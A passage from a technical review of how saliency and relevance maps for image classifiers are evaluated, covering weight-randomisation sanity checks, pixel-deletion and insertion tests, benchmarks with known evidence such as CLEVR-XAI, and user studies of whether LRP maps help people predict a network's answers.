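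A recent study of plant diseases shows why it matters how one interprets a high similarity. *FedXCrop* (2026) randomised a leaf classifier from the top and measured the average Spearman correlation with the original maps on 40 photographs of apple leaves:

| Randomised from the top down to | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
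| Upper middle blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Lower middle blocks | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Early blocks | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad's maps seem to depend on the learned weights, but not much on those of the top two blocks. *FedXCrop* attributes SmoothGrad's high scores in the first two rows to low-level image structure that does not depend on what the classifier learned. But if the image alone determined the maps, randomising the whole network should have left them largely unchanged, and the correlation fell to 0.26. The retention of learned features that Binder and colleagues describe fits these numbers better.

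The arguments about noise and retained features explain much of the similarity after randomisation, but they don't explain why the maps for the cat and the dog are similar, because Sixt and colleagues did not randomise anything for those maps. A network may use some of the same fur-like features for both animals, but one would expect at least some features to count differently towards the two logits. The occlusion results don't show whether a map depends on the class either. In a photograph with one main object, blurring that object will usually lower the score of the correct class, even if the map that located it would have been the same for any other class.

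In 2025, Binder and colleagues proved that LRP scores have bounds that do not depend on the size of the weights. These bounds seem to explain only part of why LRP maps change little when the weights are randomised, because randomisation also changes which connections are positive and which neurons receive most of the relevance.

The calculation behind a map can also change without visibly changing the map. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which comes partly from the Berlin institutes that developed LRP, describes relevance as travelling along many paths from the output to the pixels. It measures how differently a trained and a randomised network distribute relevance over these paths. The two distributions could be told apart even where the maps looked alike. This measurement is useful for studying a propagation rule, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the map.

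### Whether the task is too easy

The choice of task can also make a sound method fail the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A trained network should rely on the digit, and an untrained one may respond to it because nothing else is there. The two networks' maps could therefore agree even if the method describes both networks correctly.

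Yona and Greenfeld proposed measuring the effect of the weights over several possible tasks. If S(x; M) is the map of image x for model M, the average effect is

Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

where Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained one, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. A difference on a single task is enough to show that the method can respond to the weights.

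They designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks should rely on different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they sometimes added a rectangle or a circle next to the digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and their maps marked different objects.

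They also placed two ImageNet photographs in one image, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the group of classes that included espresso, so the network had to ignore the baboon. After further training on these pairs, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, its maps marked only the espresso, while maps for an untrained network and for the original ImageNet network marked both objects. The maps showed this difference with both the gradient and guided backpropagation, the method that had failed in 2018.

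The two-object images make it much clearer what a correct map should show. But Yona and Greenfeld tested only those two methods, so their results do not show that z-plus would pass. Their trained networks could also differ from the untrained ones in every layer. A rule that ignores the upper layers may still pass, because the pattern it converges to depends on the lower layers. Testing the influence of the class would require explaining both "espresso" and "baboon" in a single network that recognises both.

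They also acknowledge that once the tasks are fair, the randomisation test may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish good methods from mediocre ones.

### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to correct the test. They recommended keeping the signs of the scores and dividing each map by its root mean square, because the original test scaled maps by their smallest and largest values, which a single extreme pixel can change. They also preferred randomising from the bottom up, so that learned features from the lower layers do not reach the randomised layers.

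Their Smooth version of the test reduces noise by averaging the maps for 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing the trained and randomised networks. Averaging removed much of the apparent advantage of gradient-based methods, whose maps from the two networks now looked more similar, but barely affected z-plus. The largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So noise accounts for some of the difference between methods, but not most of it by this measure.

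The Efficient version compares the complexity of the maps before and after randomising the whole network. It sorts the pixel scores into bins and calculates the entropy, which is low when most scores fall into one bin and high when they are spread evenly:

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,  score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

where pᵢ is the proportion of pixels in bin i. If 90% of the trained map's pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.325. If the split is even after randomisation, it rises to 0.693 and the score is 1.13. A faithful method should have a positive score, because a random network's output is less orderly. But the entropy ignores where the pixels are. If randomisation moved all the relevance from the cat to the dog and kept the same range of values, the score would be zero.

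Hedström and colleagues checked the reliability of each version of the test by adding small and large disturbances to the images and networks. In all 16 combinations of networks, data and methods, one of the new versions was more reliable than the original, though in one combination by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. No version scored above 0.74. The rankings of methods differed strongly between the original and Efficient versions, and no method was consistently best. In some settings, the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below a random map under the Efficient version.

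The maps from all the methods, including z-plus and the epsilon rule, changed at least somewhat when the weights were randomised. Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method passes if the test is treated as yes-or-no. This does not contradict Sixt and colleagues, because a z-plus map can change when weights in the lower layers are randomised and still not depend on the weights that distinguish a cat from a dog.

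### Maps that align with the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) make the most recent attempt to explain these results in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that backward rules that remove negative terms, including z-plus and guided backpropagation, partly reconstruct the input.

A neuron with a ReLU is active only if its weights point in roughly the same direction as the input. For example, suppose eight neurons with two inputs each have weight vectors evenly spaced around a circle, and the input points midway between two adjacent vectors. Four neurons are active, and their weight vectors lie symmetrically on either side of the input, so the sum of those vectors points exactly in the input's direction.

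The ordinary gradient also multiplies each vector by a signal from the layers above, which can be negative. If the signals for the four active neurons are 1, −1, 1 and −1 in order around the circle, the sum is at right angles to the input. Removing the two negative signals gives a sum whose cosine with the input is 0.92, so the result resembles the input again even though the upper layers supplied the same signals.

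Zheng and colleagues prove that for one layer with many random neurons, whose weights favour no direction, the filtered result is approximately the input. They also show that alignment in an upper layer can improve alignment in the layer below. In VGG-16, applying the filtering rules to more layers made the maps steadily more like the image. Random weights gave closer alignment than trained ones.

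This could explain three observations. The maps look good because they resemble the photograph. They change little when the model's weights are randomised because random weights do not disturb the alignment. And they do well in occlusion tests because high-scoring pixels feed many active neurons, so removing those pixels disrupts the network.

To test their account against the earlier ones, Zheng and colleagues removed most of the weights in VGG-16's upper layers instead of randomising them, for example keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a dense layer. The maps lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against Sixt and colleagues' explanation, which they read as predicting that no change to the upper layers would affect the maps. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the rank-one theorem excludes matrices with empty columns or columns at right angles,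 and removing most of the weights makes both more likely.

They also computed one map from only the largest 10% of a layer's non-zero activations and another from only the smallest 10%. The two maps were nearly the same when computed from the higher layers. This is better evidence against Binder and colleagues' claim that large activations keep the map stable, but it does not affect their point about skip connections or parts of the image that the lower layers ignore.

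The alignment account and the rank-one theorem can both be true. The alignment account is needed to explain guided backpropagation, whose filtering is not a fixed multiplication by non-negative matrices. The theorem explains more directly why z-plus gives the same map for two classes. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the input information a network uses rather than how much each pixel mattered. Their reading has some support, because background such as leaves and branches faded from the trained network's maps but not from the random network's. But a network can pass on information about both a cat and a dog and use only part of it for the "cat" logit. A random network's maps can also resemble the photograph more closely than a trained network's, so a recognisable object in a map is not evidence that the network learned to recognise it.

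### Running the tests on a composite

An analyst who has chosen a composite can test it as follows:

1. Start with the class comparison, which is cheap and leaves the network intact. Collect images that contain two objects the network recognises, such as a cat and a dog, and explain both logits. The cat should gain relevance relative to the dog in the "cat" map and lose it in the "dog" map. Add a class that is not in the image as a further comparison.
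2. Keep the signs and divide each map by its root mean square. Because the sign of a whole z-plus map can flip, also compare each map with the inverted version of the other, as Sixt and colleagues did, and report the higher similarity.
3. Use at least two measures of similarity, including a signed rank correlation and the overlap between the highest-scoring 10% of pixels. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports one method whose smooth, positive maps still had a cosine of 0.963 after full randomisation, although the top-10% overlap had fallen to 0.109, about what chance would give.
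4. Measure the noise. Add a little noise to the image, compute the map again with the trained network and compare. If these two maps already have a correlation of only 0.3, a correlation of 0.2 after randomisation says little about the weights.
5. Randomise from the top down, with several sets of random weights, and record how much the logits change at each step. Then randomise from the bottom up.
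6. Compare the original maps with the output of an edge detector and with the maps of a fully random network.

The cosine in step 3 can be misleading because all the scores are positive and similar in size. For example, the maps (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) rank the pixels in opposite orders, yet their cosine is 0.987.

The results can be read like this:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
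| Maps for two classes differ only in scale or sign | The composite can't explain why the network preferred one of them |
| Only the strength of broad regions changes with the class | The map may show which region favoured a class, but not which details in it |
| Logits change greatly under top-down randomisation, but the map does not | The upper layers have little influence on the map |
| Neither the logits nor the map change much | The randomisation was too weak, perhaps because of skip connections |
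| The map changes no more than it does between noisy copies | Noise may explain the change |
| The map changes clearly with the class and the weights | The composite passes, but may still give the wrong pixels credit |

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* and Sarpong and Commey agree that sensitivity to the weights is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, as the last row reflects. The class comparison has a similar limit, because the network may really have counted the road under the cat equally towards "tabby cat" and "fox". Identical maps are a clear failure only when the analyst has good reason to expect a difference, such as between a cat and a dog in the same photograph.

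If a composite fails the class comparison, the analyst can extend LRP-0, or a gamma rule with a small γ, further down the network and repeat the tests. In a residual network with one dense layer, this means changing the rule in some convolutional layers too. The aim should be to pass the tests rather than to make the similarity as low as possible. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) warn in the published version of their reply that tuning a method on top-down randomisation may select noisier maps.

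## Testing a map by removing pixels or planting known evidence

A relevance map can change with the model's weights and the chosen class and still assign relevance to the wrong pixels. An analyst can check for this with a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first and records how far the model's output falls. The analyst can also build images where the location of the evidence is known and see whether the map marks it.

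### Flipping the pixels of a digit

Bach and colleagues introduced the deletion test for LRP under the name pixel flipping. They applied it to a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. White was −1 and black was 1 in their images, so multiplying a pixel by −1 turned ink into blank paper or blank paper into ink. The procedure was:

1. Compute the relevance map for the correct digit.
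2. Sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Flip the top pixels in small batches, and run the network on each altered image.
4. Average the outputs over many images, and plot them against the proportion of pixels flipped.

The output for the correct digit fell sharply, but it fell very slowly when they instead flipped the pixels with scores closest to zero. They repeated the test on all ten digits and added a run with randomly picked pixels. Near-zero pixels are an easy comparison because many of them presumably lie in the blank margin, where few methods would assign much relevance. Most later tests use a random order as the baseline.

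A falling curve shows that the flipped pixels mattered, but not why. When Bach and colleagues flipped high-scoring blank pixels, threes turned into eights. This result is more informative because the maps would lead one to expect an 8.

They tested negative scores in a similar way. They computed the map of a 3 for the class "8" and flipped the most negative pixels first. The network classified the digit as an 8 for part of the flipping sequence. When they repeated the test with a 4 and the class "9", the flips produced a noisy blob on top of a line, and the score for "9" rose only moderately.

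Bach and colleagues admit that digits favour their method a little, because a network can learn a geometric task like this well and may learn much the same features as people do. Digits also make pixels easy to remove, since nearly all of them are either black or white.

### From single pixels to regions

A pixel in a photograph has no natural opposite. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore replaced blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant block. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and f is the output for the explained class, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is

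AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

where k runs from 0 to L, the number of replaced blocks, and the angle brackets stand for the average over images. The earlier the output falls, the larger the area.

They ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections, replacing 100 blocks per image (15.7% of its pixels) and repeating this ten times with new random colours. LRP had the largest area on all three collections. The epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule with weights of 2 and −1. Deconvolution, an older backward method, came next. On one collection of scenes, the plain gradient did worse than replacing blocks in random order.

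The advantage over a random order was much smaller for the two scene collections than for ImageNet's objects. Samek and colleagues explain that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so it matters less which blocks are removed first. An AOPC from one set of images therefore can't be used to judge what counts as a good score on another.

A large area can also mean that the replacement itself upsets the network. If covering any block at all ruined the output, every ranking would get a large area. Samek and colleagues therefore also replaced the blocks in the opposite order, least relevant first, and measured the area between the two perturbation curves (ABPC):

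ABPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ [f(x⁽ᵏ⁾, least relevant first) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾, most relevant first)] ⟩

This gap is large only if removing the top blocks does much more damage than removing the bottom ones. The measure is still in use. For example, Gibaru and Nyiri's deletion scores for VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny are gaps of this kind.

Samek and colleagues compared four ways of replacing a block. Blurring removed so little that the network still recognised the images. Filling the block with the average colour for that part of the image also lowered the output only gradually. Two kinds of random colours gave much larger gaps. But this comparison used LRP maps to rank the blocks, so choosing the replacement with the largest gap may favour LRP over other methods. Several of the researchers had also helped to introduce LRP, which is another reason for other groups to repeat the comparison, and to try other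 replacements.

### What the ranking leaves out

The two-input network from earlier shows what a deletion curve can miss. Its inputs are 2 and 1, and "removing" an input means setting it to zero:

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 6 |
| Both | 0 |

LRP-0 gives the inputs relevances of 6 and −1, and z-plus gives them 4 and 1. Both rules rank x₁ first, so with either map, removing x₁ and then x₂ takes the output from 5 to 1 to 0. The AOPC is (0 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3 for both. Removing the inputs in the opposite order takes the output from 5 to 6 to 0, so the ABPC is (0 + 5 + 0)/3 = 1.67 for both. All seven rules in the earlier comparison rank x₁ first, so they all get these scores.

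The deletion test cannot detect that z-plus has the wrong sign for x₂, because it uses only the order of the scores.

One could instead compare the scores themselves with the effects of removal. Explanation infidelity does this. It is one of eight criteria that Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, bring into a common form. It averages the squared difference between the change that the map predicts and the change that occurs. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 4 and removing x₂ lowers it by −1, so for single removals the infidelities are

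LRP-0: [(6 − 4)² + (−1 + 1)²] / 2 = 2

z-plus: [(4 − 4)² + (1 + 1)²] / 2 = 2

LRP-0 and z-plus tie again. Each scores one input correctly and overstates the other by 2, which is x₁ for LRP-0 and x₂ for z-plus. The epsilon rule with ε = 1 gives scores of 3.5 and −0.25. It has the lowest infidelity of the seven, at 0.41, but loses more than a third of the relevance.

To distinguish LRP-0 from z-plus, one has to test the signs of the relevance scores by removing the inputs with negative relevance and checking whether the output rises, much as Bach and colleagues did with the digits. LRP-0 passes this test for x₂, while z-plus produces no negative scores to test.

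A deletion test does detect an error that affects the order. In the earlier example with inputs of 2 and 3, LRP-0 ranks x₂ first. Deleting x₂ first raises the output from 5 to 6, and deleting the other input then lowers it to 0. In the opposite order, the output falls from 5 to 3 to 0. The ABPC is therefore (3 − 6)/3 = −1, which is negative because the ranking is backwards.

### Edited images are unlike the training images

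Removing a patch of the cat's fur takes away evidence but also adds something new to the picture, such as a black square. Nielsen and colleagues point out that replaced pixels create sharp contrasts that the network never learned to process. If the "tabby cat" logit falls, the cause could be the missing fur or the black square.

The size of this side effect depends on the shape of the removed area. Wang and Wang showed this by including a map of random noise in a pixel-flipping comparison. Removing pixels in random order leaves speckle across the whole image, while removing them in the order given by a Grad-CAM map clears one connected area. Some of the drop in the model's output under random removal comes from the speckle and not from lost information, so a speckled map can score well for the same reason.

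A steep initial drop in the output can also be misleading. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* describes a test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 that filled removed pixels with a simple in-painting program. Removing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients made the output fall fastest at first, but it then levelled off. The review treats the early drop as an adversarial effect, in which a small edit misleads the network while most of the evidence remains. It reports no such effect for LRP or for maps made by covering parts of the image.

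Researchers have tried several ways to remove pixels without this side effect, and each has a cost:

| Method | What happens to the removed pixels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | They become black, white or an average colour | Adds sharp borders, and can fail to hide an object of that colour |
| Random colours | They become noise | Destroys the information, but adds a texture that photographs rarely have |
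| Blurring | They blend into one another | Leaves colours and coarse shapes, so may remove too little |
| In-filling | A program paints over them to match the surroundings | The program may repaint the evidence or add new evidence |
| ROAR | They take an average colour in every image, and a new network trains on the result | Requires many training runs, and tests a different network |
| ROAD | They take a weighted average of their neighbours, plus a little noise | Leaves whatever the neighbours give away |
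| Attention masking | A transformer ignores them when it computes attention | Works only for transformers |

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researcher uses the maps to remove the top-scoring pixels from every image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the maps have marked important pixels. Because the new network was trained on altered images, they are no longer unfamiliar to it.

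But the retrained network may use different evidence. Suppose a classifier relied only on the copyright tag in the horse photographs, and the maps correctly marked the tag. A network retrained without the tags would learn to recognise the horses themselves, and accuracy might hardly fall. ROAR would then give a poor score to maps that were right about the original classifier. Nielsen and colleagues make the same general objection, that retraining changes the model being explained.

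The shape of the removed area can also help the new network. If the maps follow the outlines of cats, a cat-shaped grey patch is a good clue to the label. ROAD ("remove and debias") is meant to avoid both problems by making the filled area hard to notice and leaving the network unchanged. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes it as a response to evidence that filling with a fixed value can distort the results. ROAD would probably work less well for the cat on the road, because an average of neighbouring pixels in a large patch of road is still roughly the colour of the road.

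Nielsen and colleagues added a faint copy of the map to the image instead of removing pixels. But their test measures the effect of small changes, which can differ greatly from the effect of removal.

### How much the removal method changes the result

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study published in September 2026, measured the effect of these choices. It used a vision transformer that classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The researchers tested seven attribution methods, none of them LRP, on 116 scans. They removed patches by setting them to black, to white, or to the lowest intensity in the scan, or by masking the transformer's attention. The black and white values lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans.

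The table gives the area under the curve of the network's confidence, so lower is better. Gradient attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients:

| Map | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
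| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM beat a random map by 0.176 with attention masking but by only 0.008 with black patches. HiResCAM was clearly better than random with attention masking but slightly worse than random with black patches. The black patches probably disturbed the network so much that their position hardly mattered. An analyst who used only black patches might have concluded that none of these maps contained useful information.

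The study also concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the patches are removed. The evidence for this is weaker at the top of the table, where Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout change places but never differ by more than 0.010, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The network was only 57% accurate, so it is unclear whether a more accurate one would give the same results.

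The researchers also averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes and ignored the gradients' signs. This raised the score with attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the random map's 0.512, so much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from information about the class. A method that maps a single class can therefore look better than it is when compared with one whose map covers all classes.

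A random baseline can also show that a method has failed completely, which may not be clear from its score alone. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) ran deletion tests, where lower scores are better, on networks that classify defect patterns on silicon wafers. For a ResNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.486 and a random order 0.498. For a DenseNet, Grad-CAM did worse than random, at 0.544 against 0.508. Retraining these networks with different random seeds moved the Grad-CAM scores by about 0.03, so neither difference from the baseline means much. Attention rollout did far better than random, at 0.221 against 0.480.

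### When the criteria disagree

A deletion test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest, while an insertion test restores them. Nielsen and colleagues report that the two tests often give contradictory results, which they take as a sign that neither measures faithfulness properly.

Deletion tests whether the marked pixels are necessary for the label and insertion tests whether they are sufficient, so the two can disagree even when both work perfectly. Suppose a classifier labels any photograph with a copyright tag "horse", and one photograph has two tags. A map that marks only the left tag does badly on deletion, because the right tag still triggers the label. The same map does very well on insertion, because restoring the left tag is enough to bring the label back.

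Shanklin and colleagues proved in November 2026 that such conflicts can occur between several common criteria at once. Their example has four features and a model whose score is 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations using infidelity and two criteria that look only at the top two features. Sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only those two, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when one removes them, so higher is better:

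| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the best by one criterion, and any two criteria rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. This happens because the features interact. Removing only the first feature lowers the score by 12 points, so an explanation that predicts the effect of single removals has to rank it first. But the first two features alone produce a score of only 1, so they are a poor choice for a pair that can support the prediction by itself.

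The example is a constructed proof, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen with real networks. But it involves no measurement error, so the criteria can't just be imperfect measurements of a single quantity. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness isn't fully defined until someone decides what an explanation is supposed to show, which altered inputs are relevant to that, and how to combine the results. They think these choices should depend on the explanation's purpose. Deletion is the natural test for an auditor who suspects a shortcut, because the auditor is concerned that the prediction depends on the tag.

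Other recent papers are similarly cautious about these scores. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat deletion and insertion scores as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, because the replacement values, the regions and the order can all change the result. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) adapts a standard test to alter patches instead of random single pixels, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related. It describes the resulting scores as measuring faithfulness only under that procedure.

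Sarpong and Commey note that researchers using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful, and they attribute much of the disagreement to unstated assumptions.

### Images with a known answer

CLEVR-XAI uses a task in which researchers know where the evidence is, so they don't need to edit images. Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures, each with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. The network receives a picture and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Shapes, colours, materials, sizes and positions are random, so the rest of the picture gives no clue to the sphere's material. The rendering program supplies an exact mask of the sphere.

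The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. It could hardly have done this without using the object each question asks about, so that object's mask is a fair standard for judging the maps on these questions.

Arras and colleagues measured the share of the map inside the mask and the precision of the highest-ranked pixels, keeping as many pixels as the mask contains. For simple questions that the network answered correctly, the averages were:

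| Method | Share inside the object | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| LRP (z-plus, with the bounded-input rule at the pixels) | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Z-plus in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

When the mask covered every object, the share of LRP's relevance inside it rose to 0.96, so most of the relevance that missed the target was on other objects, not on the empty surface. The network may need information from those objects to identify the tiny cyan sphere, but the target mask covers only the sphere itself.

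LRP's success depended on which rules it used in which layers. The epsilon rule did very poorly when used in every layer. This is roughly as expected, because Arras and colleagues set ε to only 0.001, which makes the rule nearly identical to LRP-0 and so close to gradient times input. Using the epsilon rule only in the last three layers did as well as the best version or slightly worse. Using it in all the fully connected layers was consistently worse. The composites that work well on ImageNet therefore had no advantage here.

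The scores in the table are also best cases. Arras and colleagues tried many versions of each method, including ten ways of combining the three colour channels, and reported the version that did best on the benchmark. Squaring the channel scores and adding them up usually gave the highest share inside the object. Squaring gives high-scoring pixels more weight. If one pixel inside the object scores 3 and one outside scores 1, squaring raises the share inside from 75% to 90%.

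Tuning also greatly affected the other methods. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with an average colour as its reference image, but 0.27 with the usual black one. A user with ordinary photographs has no masks for finding the best settings, so they could easily get the worse result.

These findings conflict with other tests. According to Arras and colleagues, the ROAR experiments found integrated gradients and guided backpropagation no better than a random map. Guided backpropagation also failed the randomisation test that Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues attribute the conflict to the other tests changing the model or its input. They also say they could not confirm that maps are worse when they lose the influence of the upper layers, at least in a 12-layer network.

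The results can be reconciled in another way. The question enters the network below its final layers and changes the activations there, so even z-plus can produce different maps for different questions. But Arras and colleagues explained only the answer the network gave and did not compare the maps for "metal" and "rubber" given the same question. A rule that produced the same map for both answers could still put all its relevance on the right object, so a high score on CLEVR-XAI does not show that a map depends on the class. The benchmark also requires maps without negative values, so it cannot detect a wrong sign.

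### Do the results carry over to photographs?

A method that does well on CLEVR-XAI may not do well on photographs, which Arras and colleagues did not test. CLEVR-XAI's images have uniform backgrounds and a handful of shapes, and the network is small compared with ImageNet classifiers. Grad-CAM came last on CLEVR-XAI but was generally the best of seven methods, including LRP, when Saporta and colleagues compared maps with radiologists' outlines. That comparison used a weaker standard, because nobody knew what those networks relied on. Still, it suggests that a ranking from one task may not hold for another.

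Grad-CAM did poorly partly because the objects were small. For objects that covered at least about 1,000 pixels, its precision rose from 0.17 to 0.55, while LRP's hardly changed. A coarse map is at a disadvantage when the target is tiny, but many photographs have one large subject.

Researchers can make the test images more realistic by planting evidence in real photographs, as Yona and Greenfeld did when they combined pairs of ImageNet photographs into single images. But planted evidence only works as a standard if the network learns to use it, which usually means training or retraining the network on the altered images. The result then applies to that network. Applying it to the network one wants to explain requires assuming that the method behaves similarly on both, which is more plausible if they have the same architecture and similar training data.

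Planted evidence and deletion tests have complementary weaknesses. With planted evidence, the correct explanation is known, but the network tested is often not the one in use. A deletion test can be run on the network in use, but it relies on images with pixels removed, which the network was not trained on. A composite that does well on both tests therefore has better support than one that does very well on only one.

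### A protocol

An analyst who wants to test a composite could proceed as follows:

1. **Decide what to test.** Use deletion to find out whether the prediction depends on the marked regions, and insertion to find out whether they are enough to support it. If the sign of the relevance matters, also remove the most negative regions separately and see whether the output rises.
2. **Fix the removal methods before computing any scores.** Choose at least two with different weaknesses, such as random colours, which add texture, and in-filling, which may leave evidence behind. For a transformer, attention masking is a good choice. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. An average is convenient, but separate results show whether the ranking of the maps depends on the replacement.
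3. **Fix the other settings too.** These include the size of the regions, the number of steps and the output to record. It is worth recording both the logit and the probability, because a probability close to 1 may barely move while the logit is already falling.
4. **Remove the regions in both orders.** Plot the curves as well as reporting the area between them, since a single number can hide a steep fall that soon levels off.
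5. **Include a random baseline.** It should remove regions of the same size as the map does. A relevance map borrowed from another image is a useful second baseline, because its regions have a realistic shape but no connection to the image being tested.
6. **Include an edge baseline.** Rank the regions by the output of an edge detector. Most networks lose accuracy when the edges disappear, so a map can easily beat a random order just by following outlines. Only an advantage over the edge detector suggests that the map contains something more specific to the network.
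7. **Report the spread.** Compute the difference between two maps' scores for each image. If d is the average difference, s its standard deviation and n the number of images, an approximate 95% interval is d ± 1.96 · s/√n. With s = 0.2, 100 images give a margin of about 0.04, and it takes more than 1,500 to reduce it to 0.01. For claims about a method in general, repeat the test on several separately trained networks.
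8. **Use different images for choosing and for testing.** If deletion scores helped to select the composite, compute the final scores on new images and with at least one removal method that played no part in the selection.

Researchers have begun to design maps around the tests used to judge them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises its rankings directly for the insertion and deletion curves. This is a reasonable way to find pixels that strongly affect the output, but it means that a good score on those curves is partly a product of the optimisation. A different test, such as planted evidence, is needed to check whether the ranking describes the network in other respects.

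## Testing whether maps help people predict and judge a model

People can find a map convincing and still not know how the network will classify a new image. Researchers have therefore tested what people can do with maps, as well as asking what they think of them. Participants predict the network's answer for a new image, judge whether an answer it gave is wrong, or classify images themselves with the network's help. Researchers can mark each response as right or wrong, so a map doesn't score well just because it looks good.

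Participants' own impressions are a poor substitute for such tests. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) had people rate their understanding of an explanation method on a five-point scale. The average was 3.8 after they used the method, but it fell to 3.5 once they learned how well they had done. Several said they had expected a better result, and nobody said they had expected a worse one.

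### Predicting a network with LRP maps

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether LRP maps help people predict a model's output in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on Pascal VOC and asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether it would recognize a cat or a horse in a photograph. Each participant made seven predictions for each animal and earned £0.50 for every correct one.

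For each prediction, participants could study 12 similar photographs from the training set. The network had found the animal in six of them, missed it in three, and reported an animal that was not there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw a relevance map next to each example. Independently, half saw the network's ten highest class scores, so the four groups had maps, scores, both or neither. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were making a prediction about, so the maps could help only if participants learned something from the examples that applied to a new image.

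Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, against 55.1% without (p = 0.045). The class scores made no significant difference, and confidence was similar in all four groups. Over 14 photographs, the gain from the maps is less than one extra correct prediction per person. Even with maps, participants did worse than they would have by answering "yes" every time. That strategy would have scored 71%, because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs (correctly in six and wrongly in four).

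Participants predicted the network's output well for photographs that it got right (79.4% correct), but poorly where it reported an absent animal (46.9%) or missed one that was present (36.7%). The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for these two kinds of error, which may be the figures for participants with maps, since they fit that group's average of 60.7%. If so, nearly all the benefit of the maps came on photographs that the network got wrong, though Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not support conclusions about separate kinds of photograph.

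Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Among people who saw maps, 83.9% of the features listed were ones a map can mark, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% among people who did not. For horses, people with maps more often named the legs, tail, belly and outline, while people without them more often named the background and colour.

The maps may have led people to neglect lighting and contrast, which can change a network's answer but do not belong to particular pixels. Participants also could not tell from a map how far the score would fall if, for example, the tail were hidden. The maps usually marked very little when the network had missed the animal.

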